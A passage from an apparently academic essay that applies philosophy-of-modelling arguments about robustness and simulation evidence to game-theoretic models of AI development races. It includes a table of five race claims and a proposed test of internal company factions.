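where r is the growth rate of the prey, b is the rate at which predators turn food into offspring and m is the predators' death rate. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the prey gain relative to their predators. If r falls from 1 to 0.8 and m rises from 0.5 to 0.7, with b at 0.1, the ratio drops from 0.20 to 0.11.

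Weisberg then adds a limit on how many prey the area can support, and then a limit on how fast each predator can eat. The first change removes the endless cycles of the simplest model, but the effect of the pesticide remains after both. He concludes that, other things being equal, this effect will occur wherever prey growth mostly controls the number of predators and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey. Scientists can trust this claim because they already have good reason to think that such equations can represent animal populations. To apply it to a particular lake, they must still find out whether its two species are linked in this way and whether anything else interferes.

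A similar claim about AI would be that, other things being equal, if a lone Unsafe developer usually takes the whole prize and developers copy whoever earns more, rushing can spread even though everyone would do better if they all chose Safe. Checking whether those conditions hold requires evidence about companies, which more simulations can't supply. Weisberg's reason for trusting the mathematics is also weaker here, because the copying equations have a poor record of predicting what people do in experiments.

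Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, rejects a common argument for robustness, that agreement between different models would be a remarkable coincidence if their result were false. The argument works for bathroom scales because if several scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person's weight caused the readings. But the real AI race does not cause a model's output in this way, so the truth of a result doesn't by itself explain why several models agree on it.

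The dispute continues. In 2025, McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected that deriving a result from another model only reveals a logical truth that a perfect reasoner would already know. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers are not perfect reasoners, so learning that a result does not need one assumption gives them reason to be more confident that it comes from the remaining assumptions. Lehtinen accepts that this is not evidence about the world, which has to come from observations that support those assumptions.

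Lehtinen also points out that replacing an assumption everyone expected to be irrelevant adds hardly any confidence in a result. Changing a grid from four neighbours to eight is therefore a weaker test of a race model than changing who gets the prize after a setback.

### The same problem in simulations of states

Pepinsky (2005), in *From Agents to Outcomes*, makes a related criticism of simulations in international relations. An engineer can learn about flight by simulating the air flowing over a wing, because physicists know how air behaves. A researcher who simulates wars has no comparable knowledge of states and must start from a disputed theory about which actors matter and what they want. The simulated data then reflect that theory and cannot serve as evidence for it.

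A simulation that matches history can still prove little, as an example from Pepinsky shows. One simulation of states reproduced the historical pattern that larger wars are rarer. Pepinsky points out that a deliberately crude story, in which each leader personally likes small wars and tires of large ones, would produce the same pattern.

He also objects that these simulations usually treat states as the only actors and place them on a flat grid with edges, without testing whether either choice affects the results. He proposes running similar simulations based on rival theories and showing that the omitted factors would not have changed the outcome.

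This is a good argument for trying divided actors, but a divided model is open to the same criticism. A modeller who gives a company a worried safety team with a veto has assumed a theory of how companies work. If the simulated company then acts carefully, that result follows from the theory and isn't evidence for it.

### Five claims about AI races

The table applies the checks to five claims from this field. The last column lists gaps in the studies behind each claim, though researchers may have filled some of them elsewhere.

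| Claim | What researchers have varied | What survived | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe can win although everyone would do better Safe | Speed advantage with risk, number of developers, networks, who bears the harm | The dilemma zone exists whenever the prize is large, but uneven networks weaken it | Developers with factions, a prize that passes to the survivor |
| Uneven networks make races safer | Two kinds of uneven network, risk with speed or detection, total or per-link payoffs | The benefit, if developers compare total payoffs | Less reliable copying, conditional strategies, networks of about five companies |
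| Blanket sanctions can reduce welfare | Level of risk, strength of the sanction, cost to the punisher | The loss, if the risk is low and punishing barely slows the punisher | A measure of welfare that includes the public |
| Falling behind makes developers take more risks | Players' last moves, statistical method, language model, persona, number of players | A barely significant effect in people after two Safe moves, and no general pattern in language models | Leads assigned at random |
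| Internal division makes races safer, or more dangerous | Nothing in a published AI race model | Neither version | All six checks |

The claim that sanctions reduce total welfare depends on counting only the developers' payoffs. At p_r = 0.2, universal caution lowers each developer's payoff by 10.6 per round. If each setback also harmed the public by more than 10.6/0.2 = 53 per round, about as much as a careful developer earns, sanctions would increase total welfare.

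An experimenter could test whether falling behind causes risk-taking by giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a one-step lead. Adding competitors has not clarified this, because *Humans Are More Diverse* found no steady rise or fall in Unsafe play as races grew from three language models to five.

The only evidence on the claim about internal division comes from worked examples, which support or contradict it depending on who holds a veto or what new leaders do.

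A proper test would take just under 2 million races. Four internal decision rules, six ways of giving three powers to three factions, five speed advantages and ten levels of risk make 1,200 combinations. Each would be run 1,560 times, as would a unitary twin for each pair of speed and risk. An ordinary computer could run all these races if the factions follow written rules. If language models played the factions, a nine-round race between two companies with three factions each would require about 54 answers, and the full test more than 100 million. A modeller could first use the written rules to find the combinations in which the divided developer and its twin behave differently, then run only those with language models.
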